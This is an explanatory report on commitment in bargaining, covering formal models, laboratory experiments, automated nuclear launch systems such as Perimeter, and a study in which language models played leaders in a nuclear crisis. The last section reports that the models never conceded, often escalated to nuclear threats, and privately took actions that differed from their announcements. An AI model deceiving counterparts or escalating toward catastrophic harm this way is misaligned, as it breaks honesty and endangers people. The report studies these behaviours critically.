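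For example, suppose that each commitment has a 10 percent chance of decaying in each period, and that a period's delay reduces the value of a deal by 5 percent. At least one commitment decays in 19 percent of periods, so the wait averages a little over five periods and wastes about 22 percent of the pie. If the chance of decay is 50 percent, the waste is about 7 percent. Commitments that are harder to undo therefore waste more, but even at the 10 percent rate, the loss is far smaller than the 81 percent lost to permanent commitments at q = 0.9. The comparison assumes that nothing worse than delay happens in the meantime, which the governments of July 1914 could not count on.

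Miettinen's survey in Karagözoğlu and Hyndman cites some field evidence for random decay. If commitments lapse at a steady rate, a dispute that has lasted for weeks should be as likely to end tomorrow as a new one. Kiefer (1988) found this pattern in American labor disputes, and Kessler (1996) found no tendency for injury claims against car insurers to become more likely to settle with time. Fenn and Rickman (1999) did find such a tendency in British health claims, as theories based on private information would predict. A steady rate of settlement could have other causes, so the American figures are only weak support for the 2014 model. In 2022 Miettinen knew of no clean laboratory test of models in this family, but Chlaß and Miettinen have since studied credible commitments experimentally in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025).

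### Commitments that last for one offer

Collisions can disappear if commitments last only one round and the parties take turns making offers. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of alternating offers, delay shrinks the amount to be divided, and the first proposer offers just enough to make the other side accept immediately. The first proposer has a small advantage, keeping about 53 percent if each round of delay shrinks the amount by 10 percent.

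In the published version of *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) assume that before each offer, both sides can commit to reject anything below some share. The commitments always hold, but they expire at the end of the round, and committing to a larger share costs slightly more. The parties still agree immediately, but the second mover gets the 53 percent.

A one-round example shows why. Suppose that rejecting the offer leads to an equal split after a delay, worth 0.45 to each side today. The proposer will give up as much as 0.55 to avoid the delay, so the responder commits to accepting no less than 0.55, and the proposer offers exactly that. A commitment would only cost the proposer money, because he already controls the offer and his commitment cannot change the demand of a responder who is bound. If rejection left both sides with nothing, the responder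 would get the whole pie.

No collision occurs because the proposer has no reason to commit. This result depends on both sides knowing whose turn it is and on commitments expiring. Miettinen and Perea note that if the parties expected their commitments to bind in later rounds too, there would be waste again.

### More than two parties

Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in the published version of *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, extended the analysis to three or more players who must all agree, as the members of many international bodies must. Before each round, every player can announce the minimum share it requires for its vote. Each announcement becomes binding with the same fixed probability, for that round only. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division. If the proposal fails, the players try again later, when a deal is worth less.

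Under unanimity, an equilibrium with delay always exists. Each player demands so much that agreement in a given round is possible only if at most one commitment holds. If each commitment holds with a probability of 20 percent, the chance of this is 90 percent for three players, 38 percent for ten and about 2 percent for 27, the number of members in the European Union. No player gains by moderating its demand alone, because to make a deal more likely it would have to reduce the demand to what it could get by waiting, and committing would then bring no benefit.

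A moderate equilibrium, with compatible demands and no delay, exists only if commitments are reliable enough. When they often fail, some player will demand more, hoping to take the share that a failed commitment leaves unclaimed. The reliability needed rises with the number of players, so moderate demands are harder to sustain in larger groups. Crawford similarly found that disagreement is unavoidable when binding commitments are rare. In the 2008 model, by contrast, the cost of commitment rules out moderate demands however reliable commitments are.

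The problem disappears if a proposal can pass without everyone's vote. Miettinen and Vanberg illustrate this with three players, two of whom must agree. A proposer needs only one more vote and seeks it from the player who demands less, so a player who has committed to a high share gets left out. Each can improve its chances by demanding slightly less than its rival, and this competition continues until commitments have no effect. The players agree in the first round, and each expects a third of the pie. Even a rule that requires all votes but one produces this result, however large the group.

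Majority rule lets a majority impose a decision that harms the minority, and the unanimity rule prevents this. The model also considers only how to divide a fixed amount, not whether the decision is a good one. Still, it helps explain why a veto makes public ultimatums attractive. Miettinen and Vanberg cite the Turkish president's public stance on Finland's and Sweden's NATO applications. Observers interpreted his stance as an attempt to extract concessions from the United States and other members.

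Bargaining between two parties always requires unanimity. If one commits to demanding too much, the other cannot turn to a partner who demands less, so two rivals lack the competition that restrains demands in a larger group.

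## Laboratory tests: what people do when they can bind themselves

The models predict frequent collisions when negotiators can bind themselves cheaply and imperfectly, but in the laboratory, most people who can bind themselves ask for about half.

Few experimenters have let both sides commit without seeing each other's choice. In an early study, *"Locking-in" Effects During a Game of Chicken*, Deutsch and Lewicki (1970) let players lock themselves in. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people bargain through delegates whose incentives the other side could see. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, this helped whichever side sent the delegate, but the design, unlike that of their own experiment, did not allow two blind commitments to collide.

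### Dividing 12 euros

The experiment builds on the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers a division and a responder accepts or rejects it. The two players divide 12 euros in whole euros. If they reach an impasse, the proposer gets 2 euros and the responder gets nothing, so an agreement is worth 10 euros more to the pair than an impasse. There are three treatments:

- **Nobody can commit.** The responder sets the smallest offer she will accept, and the proposer makes an offer without knowing it.
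- **Only the responder can commit.** The proposer sees the commitment before making an offer.
- **Both can commit at once.** Neither sees the other's commitment until both have chosen. If the two add up to more than 12 euros, an impasse is certain.

Commitments cost nothing and always hold. A responder who has committed to a minimum of 6 euros can later raise it but not lower it. The participants were 288 students in Jena, Germany, with 96 in each treatment. They kept the same role for 16 rounds, faced a new opponent in every round, and learned afterward what both had done.

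If players care only about money, the proposer should take all 12 euros when nobody can commit. When only the responder can commit, she should commit to 10 euros and leave the proposer the 2 euros he would get from an impasse.

When both can commit, any two commitments that add up to exactly 12 euros and leave the proposer at least 2 form an equilibrium. But the proposer has a good reason to wait. If he commits to 6 euros and the responder has also committed to 6, he gets 6, the same as if he had waited. If she has committed to 7, he gets 2 instead of the 5 he would have got by waiting. Committing can therefore hurt him and never helps. Chlaß and Miettinen predicted that proposers would see this and wait, and that responders would again take 10, so no treatment should end in an impasse.

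### What the players did

Responders who could commit asked for 6.4 euros on average, far below the predicted 10. This average is probably a little high, because the estimate treats a commitment of 6 as anything from 6 to 6.99. No responder committed to 10 euros. When nobody could commit, seven proposers made a total of 39 attempts to keep 10 euros or more.

Without commitments, about 80 percent of experienced proposers tried to keep 7 euros or more. When only responders could commit, about 80 percent of them were asking for 5 or 6 euros by the later rounds. When both sides could commit, almost everyone in both roles did.

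An agreement pays each pair 12 euros and an impasse pays 2, so the average payoffs imply how many bargains failed. These figures come from the straight-line trends that Chlaß and Miettinen fitted to the payoffs:

| Who can commit | Impasses, first round | Impasses, last round | Proposer's average, last round | Responder's average, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 26% | 25% | €5.9 | €3.6 |
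| Responder only | 22% | 3% | €5.7 | €5.9 |
| Both at once | 32% | 0% | €6.1 | €6.0 |

The last row adds up to slightly more than 12 euros because the fitted line overshoots. In their published abstract, Chlaß and Miettinen also describe late rounds with commitment as almost 100 percent efficient, which they call surprising.

They also write that agreement was more likely in both commitment treatments from the outset. The payoff trends do not support this for blind commitments, which seem to have caused the most failures at first. These trends are straight lines, so they are only a rough guide to the first round, but the gap between proposers' and responders' earnings also points to a substantial number of early collisions. Over all 16 rounds, proposers in this treatment earned 0.35 euros more than responders. If the agreed divisions were equal on average, the gap comes from the 2 euros that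 only proposers receive in an impasse, and about one bargain in six must have failed.

Commitments probably reduced waste partly by showing proposers the least they had to offer. In the ordinary ultimatum game, a proposer has to guess what the responder will accept, and in this experiment a quarter of those bargains failed even after 15 rounds of practice.

### How blind commitments came to fit

A *focal point* is an outcome that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. The 12 euros can be divided in eleven ways that leave the proposer at least 2 euros. If each player picked one at random and committed to their own share of it, the commitments would be incompatible 45 percent of the time. An equal split gives both players the same obvious choice.

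Even here, the players could divide either the whole sum equally or only the gain from agreement. Dividing the whole sum gives each player 6 euros. The proposer would get 2 euros even without an agreement, so dividing only the gain gives the proposer 7 and the responder 5. If the proposer commits to 7 by dividing the gain and the responder commits to 6 by dividing the whole sum, their commitments collide. The players overcame this difficulty, and nearly all commitments ended up at 5 or 6.

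Proposers' commitments seem to have helped them as a group, even though no proposer could influence a responder who had already chosen. A responder who asks for 7 euros instead of 6 gains 1 euro if the proposer is flexible and loses 6 if he has committed to 6, so asking for more pays only if fewer than one proposer in seven has made that commitment. Responders who met committed proposers therefore had reason to ask the next one for less. When only responders could commit, they faced no such risk, and about a fifth of them went on asking for 7 or more. By the last rounds, proposers earned about 0.38 euros more per bargain when they could commit too. An individual proposer would have lost nothing by waiting, but proposers as a group benefited from a reputation for standing firm on half.

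This kind of learning depends on collisions being frequent and doing little harm. Governments in a nuclear crisis do not get 15 practice rounds, so the first-round figures may be more relevant to them. But an impasse in Jena cost a pair only 10 euros. People facing a much larger loss might be more careful from the start, and diplomats have precedents that students in an unfamiliar game do not. The experiment cannot show whether these advantages would outweigh the lack of practice.

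The experiment also does not test the most pessimistic theory. Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 prediction of almost certain conflict applies to commitments that cost a little and sometimes fail, unlike those in Jena. The results show that people can coordinate when compatible commitments are an equilibrium, but not that they would when every player has an incentive to claim everything.

### Why people asked for half

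A dislike of unequal outcomes, the obvious explanation, cannot fully explain this result. A responder who can commit is in nearly the same position as a proposer in the ultimatum game, since each can claim almost everything and leave the other to accept or refuse. Yet proposers claimed much more than responders did, and the gap grew with experience.

People also make mistakes. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones, and they all take this into account. Responders should then avoid extreme commitments, because proposers might refuse them. This fits what responders did when only they could commit. But if responders' commitments are even slightly unpredictable, a proposer does strictly better by waiting, so the model cannot explain why nearly all proposers committed to half.

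Chlaß and Miettinen prefer two other explanations. One is reciprocity, in a model by Cox and colleagues (2007) in which people resent an opponent who has made it impossible for them to get an equal share. Suppose a resentful player counts each euro the other gains as a loss of two thirds of a euro. If a responder is offered 5 euros, she gains 5 compared with an impasse, and the proposer also gains 5, because he gets 7 instead of 2. She accepts, and would even accept 4, so the proposer can safely keep 8. If the responder instead commits to 7 euros, the proposer would gain only 3 by agreeing, because he would get 5 instead of 2. He counts the responder's gain of 7 as a loss of about 4.7, so he prefers the impasse. He would refuse any commitment to more than 6 euros.

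The value of two thirds fits the data well, but Chlaß and Miettinen did not measure it separately. The explanation also depends on the unequal impasse payoffs. If both players got nothing from an impasse, the same resentful person would refuse anything below 4.80 euros in either role, and a responder could safely commit to 7. Repeating the experiment with equal impasse payoffs would therefore help test the explanation.

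The other explanation is that people care about having as many real options as their opponent. In the ultimatum game, the proposer can choose among many offers, while the responder can only accept or reject. A responder who commits narrows the proposer's choice. If both commit to 6 euros, each has the same two options, an equal split or an impasse, and neither has reason to feel dominated.

To test this idea, Chlaß and Miettinen gave participants a questionnaire on moral reasoning. In the treatment without commitments, responders who reasoned in terms of equal rights held out for more, as expected. Proposers who reasoned this way also demanded more at first, which fits the explanation poorly, but this effect had disappeared by the last round. The results give at best moderate support to the explanation, which the researchers developed alongside the data.

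### People who leave themselves a way out

Players in Jena could choose how much to demand but not how firmly to bind themselves. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders choose both. Before seeing an offer, each responder set a minimum and a revoking cost, which she would pay if she accepted less. As with the forfeit in Schelling's house sale, the commitment was fully credible only if this cost exceeded anything she could gain by backing down.

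Fewer than 40 percent of responders chose a cost high enough to make their commitment fully credible, although proposers offered more to those who did. Women and people who disliked unequal outcomes were especially likely to keep the option of backing down.

They do not seem to have done this to keep a deal possible. In a further treatment, Chen and colleagues told responders the smallest share that their proposer would accept. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, this information did not affect responders' commitments, as it should have if they were trying to avoid incompatible demands.

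In Jena, by contrast, responders asked for about a third of a euro less when proposers could also commit. Experience of collisions may explain part of the difference, although those responders were already slightly more cautious in the first round. In both experiments, most people stopped well short of the most aggressive commitment available, and the risk of a collision explains at most a small part of their restraint. This restraint is useful, but people may not adjust it much when the risk changes.

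Practice does not always make people gentler. *The bargaining power of commitment* (2015) describes an experiment on a version of chicken in which one player could send a threat before the other moved. Players overlooked the advantage of committing themselves in the first period, but learned with repetition that threats could raise their payoffs. Many also bluffed, and lost bargaining power as a result. The different lessons make sense, because a player whose threat is seen before the other moves runs less risk of a collision than one who commits without knowing what the other is doing.

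### Opponents who never yield

The players in Jena had no particular reason to think that an opponent would insist on most of the money. Abreu and Gul (2000) modeled what happens when bargainers know that some people are obstinate, always making the same demand and never accepting less. An ordinary bargainer can then profit by imitating them, since the other side cannot tell the difference and may give in. If both sides do this, they end up in a war of attrition, although neither is really committed.

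Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested this model in *Bargaining and Reputation* by adding obstinate bargainers to a series of laboratory experiments. As predicted, ordinary participants copied the obstinate bargainers' demands. Others accommodated those demands from the start, which reduced the number of conflicts. But participants made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer than predicted.

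This limits how far the equal split can be trusted to prevent collisions. It stands out because both players expect it to, so a few people who are known to ignore it can give everyone else a reason to ignore it too. Embrey and colleagues also found an important departure from the theory. Rational imitators should stop at the right moment, but the participants who imitated held out too long.

### When the parties disagree about what is fair

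An equal split is harder to identify when each party has private information. Konrad and Thum (2014) modeled negotiations over a shared project in which each party's cost of contributing is known only to that party, and predicted that a commitment by one side would make agreement less likely. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested this and found that the effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for people who were not simply maximizing their payoffs.

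Even with full information, the parties may disagree about what is fair. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, created such a dispute among 172 participants in the United States. Each pair played two department heads negotiating how to divide a salary budget, after a general knowledge quiz had determined which of them had performed better. In the past, the company had given 75 percent to the better performer. The higher scorer could appeal to this precedent, and the lower scorer to equality.

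In one treatment, the pairs exchanged offers and messages for up to ten minutes, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. In another, the higher scorer could also end the talks at any moment with an irrevocable final offer. In a third, the higher scorer made a final offer without any talks beforehand.

Only three of the 86 pairs failed to agree: one of 29 in the first treatment, none of 29 in the second and two of 28 in the third. In agreements, the higher scorer received an average of 55 percent of the budget with talks alone, 60 percent with talks and the option of a final offer, and 64 percent with only a final offer. Nearly all settlements fell between the two focal points. The disagreement about fairness affected how pairs divided the budget but rarely prevented them from agreeing.

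Only three higher scorers in the second treatment used their final offer. The option had its effect mainly by changing the lower scorers' replies to opening offers. In these replies, lower scorers offered the other side an average of 45 percent in pairs without the option and 54 percent in pairs with it. The higher scorers' opening offers were almost the same in both treatments.

Talking was probably essential to this success. Before bargaining, Bolton and Karagözoğlu asked each participant privately what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. In the first treatment, higher scorers thought on average that they should get 65 percent of the budget. Lower scorers thought the higher scorer should get 56 percent, leaving 44 percent for themselves, so the two claims added up to 109 percent. If both sides had irrevocably committed to what they considered fair without seeing each other's commitment,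 an average pair would have collided. Their opening offers were even further apart, with average claims of 72 and 54 percent.

Only the higher scorer in this experiment could make an irrevocable offer, so it did not test what happens when both sides commit. Participants earned about $23 on average, and most had little reason to hold out for a principle. But the experiment does suggest why the blind commitments in Jena are an easy case. Students there were dividing money that neither had earned, and they could settle on 6 euros each. People who have worked for the money may overestimate their own contribution, and then even moderate demands can be incompatible.

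In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* (Colzani and Santos-Pinto, 2021), pairs performed either an easy or a hard task and then bargained over a sum that depended on their performance. Colzani and Santos-Pinto varied the difficulty to change how confident participants were that they had done better than others. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task as after the hard one.

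## Automated nuclear launch as a way to make threats believable

A leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute can still change his mind, which makes the threat hard to believe. Giving the decision to a machine would remove that chance to reconsider. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this commits a leader more firmly than making public threats, putting forces on high alert or letting officers order a launch, all of which still require a person to decide to launch. The Soviet Union built something close to an automated launch system during the Cold War, but for a different purpose.

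### Perimeter

In the 1970s, Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack that would kill them before they could order retaliation. Their engineers responded with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles. This switches the system on.
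2. Equipment at the station monitors its link to the General Staff and checks for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the link breaks and the sensors detect explosions, the equipment composes a launch order and transmits it to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. These rockets take off and spend about 30 minutes broadcasting the order to nuclear missiles across the country, which can fire without their local crews.

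The Soviet military rehearsed this sequence on November 13, 1984. A rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, and the missile flew to a test area in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked both launches, but they looked like an ordinary test. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

Witnesses disagree about whether Perimeter could launch without human help. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the system and that nobody needed to push a button (Hines and Mishulovich, *Interview with Colonel General*). But Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said a year later that the military had never adopted the automatic trigger (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995,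 *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). According to Surikov, his team designed the trigger and two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself.

Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that most accounts are closer to Surikov's, although experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. In these accounts, the system passed launch authority to duty officers in a protected bunker once it had detected an attack and lost contact with the leadership. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that the Soviets had judged full automation too risky.

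Hoffman also called the secrecy around Perimeter a dangerous mistake. An attacker who does not know that retaliation is guaranteed has no extra reason to hold back. The Independent reported at the time that even after Blair published his description, other specialists thought such a system unlikely, though not impossible. So for most of a decade, Perimeter could have done little to deter the United States.

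Perimeter may still have been useful to Soviet leaders. Korobushin said that satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but that the military did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar picked it up, at about 14 minutes. Leaders who feared losing their missiles would have had to decide whether to launch within those 14 minutes. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait to see whether the attack was real, because retaliation would follow even if they died. According to The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had helped to perfect the system, described it as insurance against hasty decisions based on unverified information. This benefit did not depend on the enemy knowing about the system.

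The United States relied on people for the same purpose. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study.

### An automated threat over Estonia

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation. In three survey experiments in the United Kingdom, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a similar machine could help an aggressor keep what it had seized. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, President Vladimir Putin had publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

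In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if they detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. The second also said that the automated system was on.

The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the public, each of whom read one version chosen at random. The second, in February 2024, covered about 1,060 people and left out the statements about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. This made the contrast weaker but more realistic, since an automated system might include an override. The third, in October 2024, covered 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

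The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the human-controlled one.

| | Public, first survey | Public, second survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of a launch if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for intervening | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
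| Expected chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first survey, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. But support for intervening was between 42 and 47 percent in both cases. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) put the increase in the public's expectation of a launch at over 13 points and call the changes in attitude meaningful but modest.

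The result for MPs is the most relevant to policy and the least certain. A difference of 9 points among 117 people amounts to about ten MPs. If automation had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

The size of automation's effect also depends on the measure. MPs first read a version in which Putin issued a warning without mentioning nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale of opposition to intervening, an explicit threat under human control raised the average by 0.39 points, and automation added another 0.18. The share of MPs who supported intervening fell by about 13 percentage points between the vague warning and the automated threat, with automation accounting for 9 of them. Automation seems to have changed the position of some MPs who were already close to switching sides, without changing most MPs' views very much.

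### Why MPs backed down from a threat they found no more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to work by making a launch seem more likely. It did not work that way among MPs, and even in the first public survey, the perceived likelihood of a launch explained only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to intervene.

They suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with it. People who are less sure about a catastrophic risk may prefer the safer course even if their best guess has not changed. MPs may also have thought that voters would forgive a retreat from an unprecedented machine more easily than a retreat from a familiar kind of threat. The surveys did not test either explanation.

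The public expected more accidents under automation, and Schwartz and Horowitz think this fear could also help the aggressor. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a machine that may launch by mistake also endangers people who give in to the threat. Under human control, MPs put the chance of a launch at 38.5 percent if NATO intervened and the chance of a mistaken launch at 26.3 percent if it did not, so intervening added about 12 points of risk. Under automation, it added about 11. In the first public survey, automation raised both estimates by roughly the same amount. Based on these estimates, respondents had no more reason to give in to an automated threat than to a human-controlled one, unless they assumed that giving in would get the machine switched off sooner.

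MPs did not expect significantly more accidents under automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have more faith in the testing a government would carry out first. If leaders elsewhere share that faith, fear of accidents will be less likely to deter them from building such a system.

### If both sides automate

The surveys measured reactions to one automated threat against a country that had made none of its own, so any claim about what would happen if both sides made such threats is an inference.

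Two systems that launch only after nuclear explosions on their own territory are compatible, since both can stay on without either side giving anything up. The danger comes from mistakes, because a mistaken launch by one side is a real attack on the other. Suppose each system has a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake during a crisis. The chance of nuclear war is then about 2 percent, because a mistaken launch by either system automatically triggers the other. If a human operator on each side catches nine out of ten mistakes, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

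Systems built to coerce can also collide when they work as designed. Suppose Russia's system will launch nuclear weapons if NATO aircraft attack its troops in Estonia, and NATO has programmed its aircraft to attack once Russian troops cross the border. Each is a conditional commitment, like the alliance promises of 1914. If Russia learns of NATO's program in time, it can cancel the invasion. If each side activates its system before learning about the other's, an invasion that Russia expected to be safe leads to a nuclear launch without anyone making another decision.

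Automating a punishment is less binding than locking a steering wheel, because the threatener can still give up his demand. In the survey scenario, Putin could withdraw from Estonia even with his system switched on. Two automated threats therefore leave a way out as long as each side can still do what the other requires. That way out disappears when one system's response is the other's trigger, as in the example.

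If automation does make threats more effective, each government has a reason to automate first and leave the other to choose between yielding and disaster. This creates a *commitment race*, in which each party gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. Judging by Perimeter, it could take a very long time for one side in such a race to learn of the other's commitment. If both sides finished their systems, neither would have an advantage, but both would still face the risk of mistakes.

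### Proving that the machine is on

Respondents in the surveys were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, so the surveys did not test the hardest step for a real coercer, which is proving this to an enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a government would be unlikely to share the program's source code, since the enemy might find a weakness in it. Even the full code would not show that the program was connected to the missiles, or that nobody could override it. Programs that bargain over money might be able to inspect each other, but a nuclear command system has to stay secret to survive an attack.

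Leaders are also reluctant to give up control over such decisions, so others may doubt that they have done so. A leader can strengthen the claim by testing the system or by announcing it publicly, which would make it embarrassing to be caught lying. But a test doesn't help if observers don't recognize it, and the Americans watched the 1984 rehearsal without understanding what it was. Perimeter was also normally off, so even an enemy who knew it existed would have needed to find out whether it was on.

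Bluffing is tempting because outsiders cannot tell a working system from a convincing lie, and the bluffer gains the leverage without the risk of a malfunction. Suppose the opponent's critical risk is 10 percent, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that if the opponent crossed the line, a genuine system would launch 90 percent of the time and a bluffing leader only 2 percent of the time. The opponent should then yield if there is more than a one in eleven chance that the system is real.

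This supports Schwartz and Horowitz's argument that a claim can work without being fully believed. But if low standards of proof encourage many leaders to bluff, fewer than one claim in eleven may be true, and opponents should then ignore them. An opponent who wrongly dismisses a genuine system cannot correct the mistake after it launches.

### The false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was a computer error and reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. Horowitz thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine.

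Korobushin's description of Soviet procedure makes this less certain. If the military waited for radar to confirm a satellite warning, a report from Petrov would not have been enough, and the radar would have found nothing. Still, frightened leaders might have acted without waiting for radar, and a system programmed to act on the first warning would have done so.

An automated threat meant to coerce is likely to need a more error-prone trigger than one meant only to guarantee retaliation. Perimeter required someone to have switched it on, and then both a loss of contact and physical signs of nuclear explosions. A satellite error like the one in 1983 could not have met these conditions. The system in the Estonia scenario would launch on detecting missiles or aircraft, the kind of detection that the Soviet warning system got wrong. It could not wait for explosions on Russian soil, because its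 purpose was to punish a conventional attack on troops abroad.

A warning system based on machine learning, in which a program infers rules from examples, would have almost no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train it largely on simulated data. People may also choose data that confirm their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it selective information about American aggressiveness, and its biased results contributed to a Soviet alert during a NATO exercise in 1983.

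Keeping a person in the system helps only if that person is willing to overrule it. People tend to trust computers too much (*automation bias*), so the next officer in Petrov's position may accept what the screen shows. Horowitz expects this danger to be greatest while a technology is new and people think it works better than it does.

### Can automation make deterrence steadier?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own Dead Hand. New weapons such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond to an attack, so an enemy might hope to destroy the US command system before anyone could order retaliation. A guaranteed response would remove that hope. Yarynich's argument supports theirs, since leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

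Both arguments are reasonable for a defensive system, but the benefit comes from the certainty of retaliation, which a country can get in other ways. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening the forces and communications that would survive a first strike. Horowitz expects countries confident in these forces to take fewer risks with AI. Countries with weak forces would gain the most from automation, but they may have the least reliable sensors and would be under the most pressure to switch the system on early.

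AI could also give leaders more time without controlling the launch, by detecting attacks sooner and more accurately. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are relatively optimistic about AI in nuclear systems, support such uses but insist that people decide whether to fire. Governments would also struggle to keep an automated launch system purely defensive. Once the system exists, a leader losing a conventional war could give it a new trigger and use it to make demands.

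### Pledges to keep humans in control

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control over nuclear decisions in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Russia had made no such pledge when Schwartz and Horowitz published their study in January 2026.

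In August 2026, they still described the understanding between the United States and China as informal. They called for more of the nine nuclear-armed countries to join a binding agreement and write it into their own laws. They conceded that compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify, but thought a country would face worse consequences for breaking a formal promise.

The wording of such a promise would matter. A rule that required only a human decision would have allowed Perimeter, because in most accounts officers in a bunker made the final decision to launch. Those officers would have had no contact with their superiors, and their only evidence of what had happened outside would have come from the machine.

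## Language models playing leaders in a nuclear crisis

An AI system could affect a nuclear crisis by advising the people who control the missiles. To see how such systems might reason, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. (A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own.) He reported the results in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). The models never made a concession, but they had no way to commit themselves irrevocably. The games are therefore evidence about how willing the models were to yield, but they cannot show how often irrevocable commitments collide.

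### The rules of the game

Payne tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. Newer models have since replaced all three.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement or action until the following turn.

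The models chose from 30 options. Eight were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One was a return to the starting positions, and the other 21 were escalations, from diplomatic protests to all-out nuclear war.

After each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A lead of five points won the game. If both sides escalated equally, both lost forces but neither gained territory. A player therefore usually did worst by choosing a milder option than its opponent, whereas in chicken the worst outcome is a crash. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn. Payne compares the structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

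### Stepping down without giving way

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of all actions.

The models did sometimes de-escalate. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration", and found that the opponent de-escalated after 25 percent of them. For actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, the paper gives the rate as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 out of 28) in another. Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both apply the 25 percent figure to tactical nuclear use.

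All of these rates are low, but one would also need to know how often opponents stepped down after conventional moves to tell whether the nuclear actions made them less likely to do so.

Verbal threats succeeded at about the same rate. Payne found 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often did not carry them out.

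The models had good reason to distrust one another's announcements. Claude usually did what it announced when little was at stake, but 70 percent of its actions in the middle of the range went further than announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time.

Payne also argues that two sides that believe each other's threats may escalate faster. His main evidence is a single game between two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible. They turned to nuclear weapons on turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other's credibility just as highly and played all 40 turns without going beyond the first nuclear step. Two copies of Gemini, which gave each other low credibility ratings, took a nuclear step on the first turn. The games also used different scenarios, so they do not show that credibility caused the faster escalation.

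### What happened in 95 percent of the games

The most widely quoted figure was 95 percent. Common Dreams reported that the models "decided to deploy nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios". Payne's paper uses the figure for two different events, each of which happened in 20 of the 21 games. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026), also uses it for both.

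| What happened | Games (out of 21) |
|---|---|
| At least one side made a nuclear threat or went further | 21 |
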